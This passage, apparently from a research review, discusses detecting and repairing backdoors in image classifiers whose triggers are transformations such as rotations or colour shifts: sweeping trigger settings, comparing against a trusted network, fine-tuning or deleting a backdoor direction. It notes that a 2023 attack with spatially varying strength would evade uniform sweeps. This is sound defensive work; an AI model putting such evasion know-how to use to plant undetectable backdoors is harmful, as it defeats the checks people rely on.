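A backdoor should appear as a sharp rise for a single class. Wu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both saw this near the trigger setting in the tests described earlier. However, both groups already knew the target label and the type of transformation, so they showed that the signal exists but did not test how well a defender could find it without that information. A clean network's mistakes on tilted signs may also favour one class, so the recipient needs to compare the suspect network with one trained on trusted data.

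Sweeping composite triggers takes more computing but is feasible for simple ones. Testing 1,000 images under each of the 1,000 combinations counted earlier takes a million classifications, which a small network can complete in minutes on a graphics card. The 2023 attack would be harder to find because its strength varies across each image, so no uniform setting would match it exactly.

If one setting looks suspicious, the recipient can generate as many triggered images as needed. Fine-tuning on those images with their correct labels might remove the backdoor from a convolutional network. For a transformer, the recipient could compute the backdoor direction and delete it. This two-step repair may suit transformation triggers particularly well because a rotation or colour shift is easier to guess than an arbitrary patch, but it still needs a test in which the defender does not know the trigger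 beforehand.
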